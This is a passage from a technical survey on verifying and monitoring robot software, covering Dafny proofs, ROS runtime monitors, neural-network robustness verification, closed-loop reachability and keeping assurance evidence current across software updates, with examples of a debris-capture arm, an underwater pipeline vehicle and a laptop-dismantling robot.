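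Steps 1 and 2 use Python library functions that have no equivalent in Dafny, so the team wrote simplified versions. To prove that the depth filter never returns an empty cloud, they made its Dafny version return the original cloud unchanged if every point lies beyond the depth limit. The property then holds, but when the filter returns the original cloud, the next step searches for a grip on the background.

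Full proofs of such functions are hard. The thinning step was a challenge with five tasks at VerifyThis 2022, a program verification competition. The best three teams managed two, concentrating on memory safety and showing that the program terminates. Nobody proved that the output was a correctly thinned version of the input.

### How a runtime monitor reaches a verdict

Most of the other requirements concern forces, distances and contact, which depend on the hardware as well as the code. The team therefore checked them with runtime monitors. A monitor reads a sequence of events, each of which is a short record such as "pulling distance 0.301 at time 177.4 seconds". After each event it gives one of three verdicts:

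| Property | Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The point cloud has never been empty | full, full, full | Not yet known (holding so far) |
| The point cloud has never been empty | full, full, empty | Violated |
| The gripper has held the target at some point | no, no | Not yet known (unmet so far) |
| The gripper has held the target at some point | no, no, yes | Satisfied |

"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because no later event can change them. When the run ends, a special event changes "holding so far" to "satisfied" and "unmet so far" to "violated". If a "never" property is not violated, its monitor therefore reports "not yet known" for the entire mission.

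Internally, each monitor is a small state machine. The one for R1.8 checks

$$H(\mathit{grasp} \rightarrow \mathit{near}).$$

The monitor stays in its first state until an event shows that the gripper has closed. It then moves to a second state, where the requirement is unmet. If the next event shows that the gripper is near the best grasp point, the monitor returns to the first state. Otherwise, it reports a violation.

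Monitors also suit robots whose software someone else wrote. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) treat a robot's software as a black box and apply their monitor to a real robot patrolling a labyrinth.

### Attaching a monitor in ROS

The debris arm runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of libraries and tools for robot software. In a ROS robot, programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. The debris team generated its monitors with a tool that Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues introduced in *ROSMonitoring*. The user lists the topics to watch in a configuration file, and the tool generates a monitor that attaches in one of two ways.

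A listening monitor subscribes to a topic like any other node and records the messages, so the robot's software runs unchanged. An intercepting monitor sits between sender and receiver. The tool renames the topic on one side so that every message has to go through the monitor. The monitor passes each message to a separate program called an oracle, which checks it against the formal property. If the message breaks the property, the monitor can discard it. In a simulation of the Curiosity rover, Ferrando and colleagues used this to block any command to turn at a speed above 10 or drive straight at a speed above 15, so that the rover wouldn't roll over.

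Intercepting messages takes time. In a stress test with ten nodes, a single monitor had practically no effect at 1,000 messages a second. At 5,000, it made the system almost four times slower, and messages could arrive seconds late. Giving each topic its own monitor cut the overhead to about 9%.

The order of messages matters too. If "near" is sent after "grasp" but reaches the R1.8 monitor first, the monitor may report a violation that didn't occur. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extends the tool to handle ordered topics.

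The debris team's monitors checked log files after each run had ended. Monitoring during the run would have produced the same verdicts, but the robot had no way to act on them. Farrell and colleagues left responses to violations for future work.

### From reporting a violation to preventing one

Discarding a message prevents harm only if that message would have caused the harm. ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, handles long tasks such as driving to a location through *actions*, in which one program sends a goal and another accepts it and reports progress. If a progress report shows a violation and the monitor discards it, the robot keeps driving and the program that sent the goal doesn't receive the report.

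Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, therefore let the monitor reject a goal before it starts or cancel one that is under way. They tested this on a simulated mobile robot carrying a box over five metres. After two metres, a test script sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on. In a separate stress test of very short tasks, monitoring made the typical run 6.5 times slower. With one client and one server, though, it added only about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action, which hardly matters on a five-metre drive.

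Keeping a gripper closed is easy to get right, but an arm that is losing its grip on a rocket motor has no obvious safe option. Letting go leaves the motor drifting beside the spacecraft, and pulling harder may set it spinning. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes backup controllers that take over when a robot is about to break a safety limit. Using such a controller for satellite capture would require models of contact and momentum, and a validated recovery manoeuvre.

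A response also has to come in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers specify a threshold, a response and a deadline for each condition they monitor, and what happens if the monitor fails. Some monitors gain time by forecasting violations, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

A response is easier to build on the ground. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used a separate safety agent to oversee a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear environment. They formally verified that the agent meets one safety requirement, then integrated it with the robot's existing inspection software.

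### One deliberate fault and two accidental ones

The debris team first tested the arm in a simulation of weightlessness, with a 500 kg spacecraft and a 9 kg rocket motor. They then used a physical testbed with two industrial arms. One arm caught the target while the other held it and moved it as a weightless object would move when pulled.

The team tested the monitors with fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose. They reduced the grip force to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the gripper as the arm pulled. The monitors for grip force (R2.3) and pulling distance (R1.9) reported violations about 134 seconds after the arm first registered the grasp. In the log, the low force reading comes right before the record of the arm losing the target, so even a live monitor would have given little warning. This was the only fault they injected, and they already had a requirement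 that covered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the monitors would catch faults that nobody anticipated.

The runs without an injected fault were more revealing. Every monitored requirement held in simulation, but on the testbed the same two requirements failed at first:

| Requirement | In simulation | On the testbed | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1.9: pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 m | Held | Failed: the arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
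| R2.3: grip with 180 newtons | Held | Failed: 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum, and it couldn't always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

The monitors had uncovered mistakes in the requirements, and the testbed met the revised versions. Requiring exactly the gripper's maximum force had left no margin. But loosening a requirement until the robot passes also removes a warning, so an assurance case would have to justify the new limits. The team based the force range on experiments and the distance on similar real cases. R1.9 may contain another mistake, since the study gives the distance in metres in its list of requirements and in centimetres in its discussion. The formula contains only numbers, so monitoring can't show which unit is right.

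A little physics shows why 100 newtons may not always be enough. If two flat fingers each press with force $N$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, the grip resists a pull of up to

$$F = 2\mu N.$$

A grip of 40 newtons resists 24 newtons when $\mu=0.3$, but a grip of 100 newtons resists only 20 when $\mu=0.1$. On a slippery nozzle, a grip that satisfies R2.3 could therefore resist less force than the grip that failed.

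### Four kinds of reality gap

Both failures on the testbed are examples of the reality gap. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into four kinds, and the debris arm is exposed to all of them:

- **Dynamics:** the simulation gets the physics wrong or leaves out a mechanism. The simulated arm had no safety mode that shortened its pull.
- **Observation:** the simulated sensors differ from the real ones. Depth cameras can lose points on shiny surfaces, and a nozzle may well be shiny.
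- **Distribution:** the robot meets situations that the simulation never covered. The target had no initial motion in the simulation or on the testbed, but a real rocket stage may be tumbling.
- **Objective:** the test for success is too generous. The R1.8 monitor checks how close the gripper is to the grasp point, and a loose grip can pass that check.

Comparing the simulation with the testbed revealed the missing safety mode. It couldn't reveal the tumbling problem because the testbed is also a model of conditions in orbit, and both were built on the same assumption.

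### Monitoring the model's assumptions

The debris arm's monitors check requirements, but monitors can also check a model's assumptions, as they did in the simulation of the Curiosity rover. The monitor in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) does this by scoring a probabilistic model's prediction of each next state as the system runs. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) works like a gambler betting against the model.

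In their example, a robot moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the robot slips back. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every move. A successful move multiplies it by 1.1 and a slip multiplies it by 0.4. If the model is right, the best the gambler can expect is

$$0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995,$$

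so on average the wealth doesn't grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being false, however long the robot runs.

Now suppose that wind raises the true success rate to 95%. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth then grows on average by

$$0.95\ln 1.1+0.05\ln 0.4\approx0.045$$

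per move. Since $\ln 20\approx3.0$, the alarm typically comes after about 67 moves to the right. The monitors that Kurečka and colleagues propose adjust their bets as they learn. In experiments with 925 monitoring problems across 23 environments, they detected mismatches faster than earlier designs and missed fewer of them. A debris arm may make only one capture, so it can't collect evidence over 67 attempts, but it could test its model against the many force readings within one pull.

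### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether the physical system's behaviour fits the explicit requirements and assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that violations found this way show where a model's assumptions and simplifications fail to match physical behaviour. The debris team's two failures showed mismatches of this kind.

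*ROVER* (2025) includes an informal comparison of this kind. The researchers retrained a small wheeled robot's control policy after verification revealed problems, then ran the old and new versions on a real robot at half speed in a scaled-down course. The new version took a smoother path than the old one but turned more often than it had in simulation. A stricter test would have set in advance how much extra turning was acceptable.

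### Running what was verified

Generating code from the debris arm's verified model would remove the hand translation between its proofs and its program. Newer versions of Dafny can produce Python, although the library functions would still need separate evidence. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) presents a tool that generates ROS 2 packages from a system model of a robot's architecture. When an engineer changes an interface in the model, rerunning the tool updates the code without changing the developer's algorithms. This would keep an architecture diagram like the debris team's consistent with the program, but a proof about the algorithms would still have to be linked to the code separately.

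Another option is to verify a small safety component and run it unchanged on the robot. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) moved a verified "shield", which overrides unsafe commands, from simulation to a physical indoor robot without verifying it again. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, so most of the confidence in the shield has to come from the proof, which assumes that the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

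## An underwater vehicle with neural networks: verifying learned perception

The debris arm chose its grip with hand-written geometry, so its developers could say what each step should produce. An underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines has to find the pipe in grainy sonar images. Nobody knows how to write rules for that, so its developers trained a neural network on examples. The vehicle was a test problem in Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers have verified different parts of it separately.

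### Following a pipe by sonar

The version that Farrell and colleagues describe uses a BlueROV, a low-cost underwater robot. It has no GPS under water and little contact with its operators, and currents push it off course. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) explain how the software works on a simulated BlueROV2:

1. Side-scan sonars send out sound and build up an image of the seabed from the echoes as the vehicle moves.
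2. A neural network labels every pixel of the image, for example as pipe or seabed.
3. Other software estimates the pipe's position from the labels and chooses a heading, speed and depth.
4. If an obstacle is in the way, the software changes this command. A controller then divides the work among six thrusters.

In one version of the network, an image measures 100 by 512 pixels, so each image needs 51,200 labels.

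Alif's *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles* describes what a similar vehicle does when sand covers the pipe. It keeps going in the last recorded direction. If it hasn't found the pipe after 30 seconds, it returns to where it lost contact and searches in widening circles. The vehicle travels at 0.5 to 2 metres a second, so it may be 15 to 60 metres from that point before it turns back. If the pipe has turned under the sand, the vehicle can lose it permanently. The simulated BlueROV2 waits 120 seconds before it declares the pipe lost, because a shorter limit would cause false alarms over buried sections.

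### The vehicle's assurance argument

The main goal is to follow the pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. Farrell and colleagues report that the developers broke this goal down with bow-tie diagrams and GSN, and also dealt with faults, battery charge and changes of plan. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) summarises an assurance case for the BlueROV2 that Hartsell and colleagues published in 2021. They list the hazards and argue that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a test that British nuclear regulators also use.

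The evidence for the vehicle fits together roughly as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds the pipe in sonar images | Formal verification of the network | Images unlike those checked |
| The vehicle keeps a suitable distance from the pipe | Analysis of the controller and vehicle together | Whether the measured distance is right |
| The model of the vehicle is accurate | Comparison with simulation | Whether the simulator matches the sea |
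| The vehicle copes with currents | Calculations repeated during the mission | Currents outside the estimated range |
| The vehicle copes with faults and a low battery | Monitors and emergency rules | Faults that the monitors miss |

The emergency rules are the easiest part to verify because engineers wrote them by hand. They form a behaviour tree, which ranks possible actions and runs the most urgent one that applies. In the simulated BlueROV2, the highest-ranked rule sends the vehicle to the surface when its battery is low, and the lowest-ranked rule makes it circle after losing the pipe until it finds it again. A model checker could go through the combinations of such conditions, much as it does for a home robot's rules, but it could not do the same for the sonar images.

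### Why nobody can specify "this pixel is pipe"

A full specification of the sonar network would have to define, for every possible image, which pixels show pipe. If someone could write that as a formula, the vehicle could run the formula and wouldn't need the network. People also disagree about the right labels for some images. When sand covers the pipe, for example, an inspector may want the label "pipe" because the pipe is there, even though the image shows only sand.

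Researchers therefore verify something weaker, called local robustness. It requires that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Let $x_0$ be an image for which the correct label is $c$, and let $f_j(x)$ be the network's score for label $j$ on image $x$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$, within a radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon\ \rightarrow\ f_c(x)>f_j(x)\ \text{for every } j\neq c.$$

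The expression $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel, so the condition means that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the correct label still gets the highest score. For the sonar network, the condition applies separately to the label of each pixel.

This property is precise and needs no definition of a pipe, but it is much weaker than correct perception. A person still has to supply the correct label for $x_0$, and the proof covers only images very close to $x_0$. Using the network's own output as $c$ avoids the labelling, but then a network that labels every pixel "seabed" is robust even though it never finds a pipe.

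The changes a robot meets are also much larger than those in the proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems about object recognition by indoor robots. Some involve checking whether the network's answer stays the same when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. An underwater vehicle in a current moves further than that between images.

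Training a network to be robust makes proofs easier but can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a tool could also prove that the answer was robust for 66.0% of test images. The same design trained to tolerate 8 steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the tool could also prove robustness for 35.5%.

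Another approach is to describe images by what they show. In one set of problems from the competition, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers put a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer can then ask about "every position within a metre of the centre line" instead of about pixels. The proof covers every image the second network can generate in that range, but it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway if the network never learned to generate one. A similar network for sonar would have to learn how sand hides a pipe.

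Farrell and colleagues call for new specification languages for perception, including logics for reasoning about space and statements that hold with a certain probability. Such a probability would still apply only to images similar to the training data.

### How a tool bounds a network's output

To prove local robustness, a tool has to cover infinitely many images at once. The simplest way to do this is interval analysis, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range certain to contain it.

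Most of the networks in these studies use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a tiny network with two of them:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad 0.4\leq x\leq0.6.$$

Suppose $y$ must stay below $-0.25$. Since $2x-1$ runs from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The second lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference, $y$, is therefore at least $0-0.6=-0.6$ and at most $0.2-0.4=-0.2$. The upper bound is above $-0.25$, so these bounds don't prove the requirement.

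The requirement still holds. For $x$ up to 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and $y=-x$. Above 0.5, $y=(2x-1)-x=x-1$. Either way, $y$ lies between $-0.5$ and $-0.4$. The computed bounds are *sound*, because no possible output lies outside them, but *loose*. Interval analysis treated the inputs to the two ReLUs as independent, although both are $x$, so it combined the first one's value at $x=0.6$ with the second one's value at $x=0.4$.

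Splitting the input range limits how badly the values can be mismatched:

| Range of $x$ | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.6 to −0.3 |

Combining the bounds from the two halves gives $-0.6$ to $-0.3$, which proves the requirement. Splitting the upper half again tightens the overall bounds to $-0.55$ to $-0.35$, and further splits bring them arbitrarily close to the true range.

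The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs being split. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of every pixel in a sonar image would give $2^{51{,}200}$. For large networks, tools usually split on the ReLUs instead, with one case where a ReLU outputs zero and another where it passes its input through. This can also lead to a form of state explosion, since 300 undecided ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

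Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps track of how they depend on the input. In the example,

$$\alpha(2x-1)\ \leq\ \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)\ \leq\ x-0.4$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second ReLU is simply $x$, because $x$ is positive throughout. Subtracting it gives

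$$(2\alpha-1)x-\alpha\ \leq\ y\ \leq\ -0.4.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the lower bound is $-0.5$, so the bounds are now exact without splitting. The tool searches for good values of $\alpha$ automatically. In a deep network, the lines rarely fit this well and small errors build up from layer to layer, so the tool still has to split the difficult cases.

### The network and the vehicle together

Bounds on one output don't show that the vehicle stays near the pipe, because each command changes where the vehicle is and therefore what it measures next. Reachability analysis follows this loop. It starts with a set $X_0$ of possible positions, headings and speeds, and calculates a set for each later step that satisfies

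$$X_{t+1}\supseteq\{F(x,N(h(x)),w):\ x\in X_t,\ w\in W\}.$$

Here $h$ is the measurement, $N$ is the neural network that steers, $F$ is the model of the vehicle's motion, and $W$ is the set of possible currents. If none of the sets contains an unsafe position, the vehicle is safe for every step the tool has calculated, provided the model is right.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) gives a concrete property for the DARPA vehicle. For the next 30 seconds, the vehicle must stay 10 to 50 metres away, where its sonar can detect the pipe. A trained network steers the vehicle and makes a decision every two seconds, so the analysis has to cover 15 decisions. In the test scenario, the vehicle heads towards the pipe and has to turn sharply before it gets within 10 metres.

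A simpler controller shows how the calculation works. Suppose the vehicle aims to stay 30 metres from the pipe, and each decision removes 5% of the remaining error. Meanwhile, the current pushes the vehicle sideways by up to $d$ metres. If the error is at most $r_t$ now, then at the next step it is at most

$$r_{t+1}=0.95\,r_t+d.$$

The vehicle is safe as long as the error is no more than 20 metres. Starting from an error of up to 10 metres, the result depends on what the engineer assumes about the current:

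| Sideways current | $d$ per step | Largest error after 30 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 15.4 m | Safe |
| up to 1 m/s | 2 m | 26.1 m | Could leave the safe range after 16 seconds |

At the design stage, an engineer who doesn't know the current has to assume the worst, and the proof fails. During the mission, the vehicle can estimate the current and repeat the calculation from its present position. This is online reachability, which Farrell and colleagues list among the techniques for dealing with the vehicle's uncertain surroundings. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 metre a second, the calculation gives a warning while there is still time to turn away. However, the answer has to arrive within seconds, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of the current.

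Loose bounds cause more trouble with a neural network in the loop than in a single calculation, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the last step produced. If the analysis overestimates the set's width by 10% at every step, the set is about four times too wide after 15 steps, and a safe vehicle may appear unsafe.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used star sets to address this for an underwater vehicle that has to avoid a fixed object. A star set describes a region by a centre, some directions, and linear limits on how far the region extends in combinations of those directions. Passing it through a linear layer takes little computation because only the centre and directions change. At an undecided ReLU, the tool can split the star in two to keep the result exact, but it then has to track more stars.

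The closed-loop property doesn't cover the sonar images, because the steering network in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* receives two numbers, the estimated heading and distance to the pipe. A proof about steering therefore has to assume that these estimates are accurate, which local robustness of the image network doesn't show. To connect the steering proof with the robustness result, an assurance case would need a claim such as "the estimated distance is within 2 metres of the true one". For now, evidence for such a claim has to come mainly from trials.

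Monitoring can at least indicate when such assumptions are doubtful. Suppose one monitor assigns a 95% probability to the distance estimate being accurate, and another assigns a 90% probability to the vehicle model still fitting. If the two assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 85.5%. If their relationship is unknown, that probability is at least 85%. Even a rigorous proof that needs both assumptions cannot justify more confidence than the probability that they both hold.

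The simulated BlueROV2 checks whether its sonar images resemble the training data. If they don't, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If they differ even more, it stops using them to estimate where the pipe is.

A separate network diagnoses thruster damage, and its monitor uses conformal prediction. For each possible diagnosis, the monitor calculates the share of stored examples that fit their own labels no better than the new reading fits that diagnosis. If this share is 40% for the network's diagnosis and 3% for the best alternative, the monitor reports a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.97. The software uses both values to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. This check catches readings that look odd or ambiguous, but it can miss a reading that looks entirely typical of the wrong diagnosis.

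### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning are much easier to specify. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early design used large tables to choose an advisory such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". As Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, neural networks can compress these tables to fit on aircraft computers with little storage, but aviation authorities can't certify the networks unless someone can verify them exhaustively.

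The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe where the other aircraft is and how both are moving, and the network recommends the advisory with the lowest of its five output scores. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements about real situations, which they cannot do when the inputs are sonar pixels. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

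In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a tool that could check requirements like this. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex starts by letting a ReLU's output differ from the value its input should produce, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated corrections don't work, which avoids most of the $2^{300}$ combinations.

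The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks and their ten properties have since become a standard test with 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

These properties concern one decision at a time, so a network could satisfy all of them and still switch between left and right until the aircraft collide. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore study the network and the aircraft in a closed loop, as others have done for the underwater vehicle. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for this kind of analysis.

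### What the tools can verify now

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that neural-network verification "remains an open problem", despite years of effort. Eight teams took part that year, and the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

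| Networks | Parameters | What the tool must check | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores in specified situations | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, expected ranges, and whether predictions move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | Whether the car in the image is at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
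| Classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |

The 94% applies to problems that researchers designed for these tools, so it doesn't measure the share of robot networks that could be verified. Some problem sets were too easy to be informative, and a deliberately simple tool solved 46% of the problems. Other sets, including the one with 100 categories, deliberately leave out easy cases. On a set of 60 robustness problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, the best tool solved 38.

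Size is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The road-image generators are large too, but have just five inputs. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are still hard to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they label about 60% of images correctly.

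Some tools also gave wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, which discourages guessing. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, like the certificates for the model checker Kind 2.

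Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods assume that a network computes with exact real numbers. Near a boundary, the same network can give different answers on different hardware or when it adds numbers in a different order. The 2026 rules therefore required counterexamples to work in one fixed version of the software. A developer who verifies a network on a workstation and runs it on a vehicle's small computer also has to consider that the two may give different answers.

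### Robots that run on large learned models

Newer robots can use one large network for almost everything. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how these vision-language-action models combine camera images, instructions in ordinary language and movement. RT-2, an influential early example, represents movements in the same form as words and was trained on both web data and robot demonstrations. Earlier systems such as SayCan used a language model only to produce a readable plan, which another program could check before the robot moved. A vision-language-action model can go straight from images and words to movements without producing a plan.

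Developers have tried to make these robots safer in several ways. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes AutoRT, which puts a "robot constitution" into the model's instructions, and Gemini Robotics, whose developers gave it further training on safety data. SafeVLA builds a limit into training itself. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward $r$ for completing tasks while keeping the expected cost $c$ of dangerous behaviour below a threshold $d$:

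$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\leq d.$$

The limit applies to an average, so if each collision counts as 1 and $d=0.05$, a robot that collides once in every 20 tasks meets it exactly. Training may also fail to meet the limit, and the average may change in a new building. None of these methods proves anything about a particular movement.

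Other researchers put the protection outside the model. *VLSA* (2025) proposes a safety layer that developers can add to a vision-language-action model, and *Pre-VLA* (2026) proposes preemptive checks while such a model runs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* takes a similar approach, using a verified shield to override unsafe commands on an indoor robot.

Some researchers expect that the models themselves will become verifiable. They can point to ACAS Xu, where problems that once took days now take less than two minutes, and to tools that can answer some questions about networks with over 100 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models. A useful proof could also cover only part of what the robot does. It might show, for a limited range of images, that the arm never exceeds a certain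 speed near a person. Some tools now offer probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than proofs but work on larger networks.

Those who would rather surround the model with checks have two main arguments. The first is scale. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the transformers in the competition, though faster tools may reduce that gap. The second and stronger argument is that nobody has a specification to verify the model against. "Put the cup somewhere sensible" has no formal definition, and local robustness would only show that the robot does the same thing when the image changes slightly. By contrast, a proof about a separate safety controller remains valid when the developer replaces the model, as long as the model cannot bypass the controller.

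For hazards that ordinary sensors can measure, such as speed, force and distance, checks around the model are the better basis for an assurance case today. But a distance sensor can't distinguish a robot handing a knife to a cook from one handing it to a small child. A safety controller that has to make this distinction must recognise knives and children, probably with another neural network, which then needs to be verified too.

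## An unscrewing robot whose software changes: keeping the evidence up to date

Each proof described so far applies to one version of a model. If the hospital cart's developers replace release 4.2 of its controller with release 4.3, the proof in the assurance case covers only 4.2. Most robots receive software updates, and some also change their own behaviour while they work. After either kind of change, somebody has to find out which evidence still applies and produce the rest again.

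Keeping the evidence up to date can take a lot of work when it relies on theorem proving. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code, took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) points out that the proof also needs upkeep, because changes to the kernel create new statements to prove.

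### A robot that takes laptops apart

*Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a robot that dismantles laptops for refurbishment. It unsnaps a fitting, removes small screws, and peels off tape to free the screen cable. The screws vary in type and tightness, and some have damaged heads, so a fixed routine would often fail. The robot is a test case in RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt.

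The robot's software adapts in a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge. When the camera shows a new type of screw, the software detects an anomaly, plans a change and applies it. RoboSAPIENS adds a step called Legitimate. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), this step is meant to check each proposed adaptation against the safety requirements before the robot uses it.

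Yan and colleagues modelled the robot's software in RoboChart, the diagram language from the nuclear robot study, and checked four requirements:

- **SR1:** The knowledge component always responds with an image when it receives a request for one.
- **SR2:** The planning component can reach the state in which it makes a plan.
- **SR3:** The planning component never gets stuck.
- **SR4:** The planning component never falls into an endless loop of internal steps.

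These four requirements concern the adaptation process. They include nothing about screws or force, so a plan that drives the screwdriver into the laptop's battery could satisfy them all.

### One requirement from English to evidence

The process starts from an assurance case that contains the claim "SR1 is implemented". The claim below it is that model checking has verified SR1, and this second claim has an empty slot for the result.

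An engineer first rewrites SR1 in Kapture, a requirements tool, using a template in restricted English:

> When *[event]* occurs, *[event]* shall also be seen.

The engineer fills in the two events, the request and the image, using their full names from the RoboChart model. Two labels link the requirement to its claims in the assurance case.

A program then translates the sentence into a formal specification in CSP, the notation of events and traces that the nuclear robot's team also used. The specification has two modes. In the first, any event may happen. A request switches it to the second, where only further requests may happen until an image is sent, which switches it back to the first. In CSP, this is a single dense line with operators for exceptions and interruptions. The template saves the engineer from learning these operators.

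RoboTool also translates the diagram into CSP, and FDR4 runs the same kind of refinement check as in the nuclear robot study. Another program reads the report, finds the claim that the result belongs to, deletes any older evidence and attaches the new verdict. It records both failures and successes. An engineer is expected to review the case before it goes to an authority.

The translation has changed the requirement, however. SR1 says that the component "always" responds, but the specification accepts several traces in which it doesn't:

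| Events | Verdict |
|---|---|
| request, image, request, image | Accepted |
| request, request, image | Accepted, although one image answers two requests |
| request, then nothing | Accepted |
| request, request, request, and so on forever | Accepted |
| request, some other event, image | Rejected |

The check establishes only that nothing else comes between a request and its image. SR3 applies to the planning component, so it doesn't close this gap. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for a closely related template and plan to add stricter kinds of refinement check.

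Automatic translation from the diagram removes one of the manual comparisons that the indoor rover's team had to make. Somebody still has to argue that the diagram matches the robot, and the University of York's *CyPhyAssure Project* describes such an argument as informal by nature.

### A tool for each kind of property

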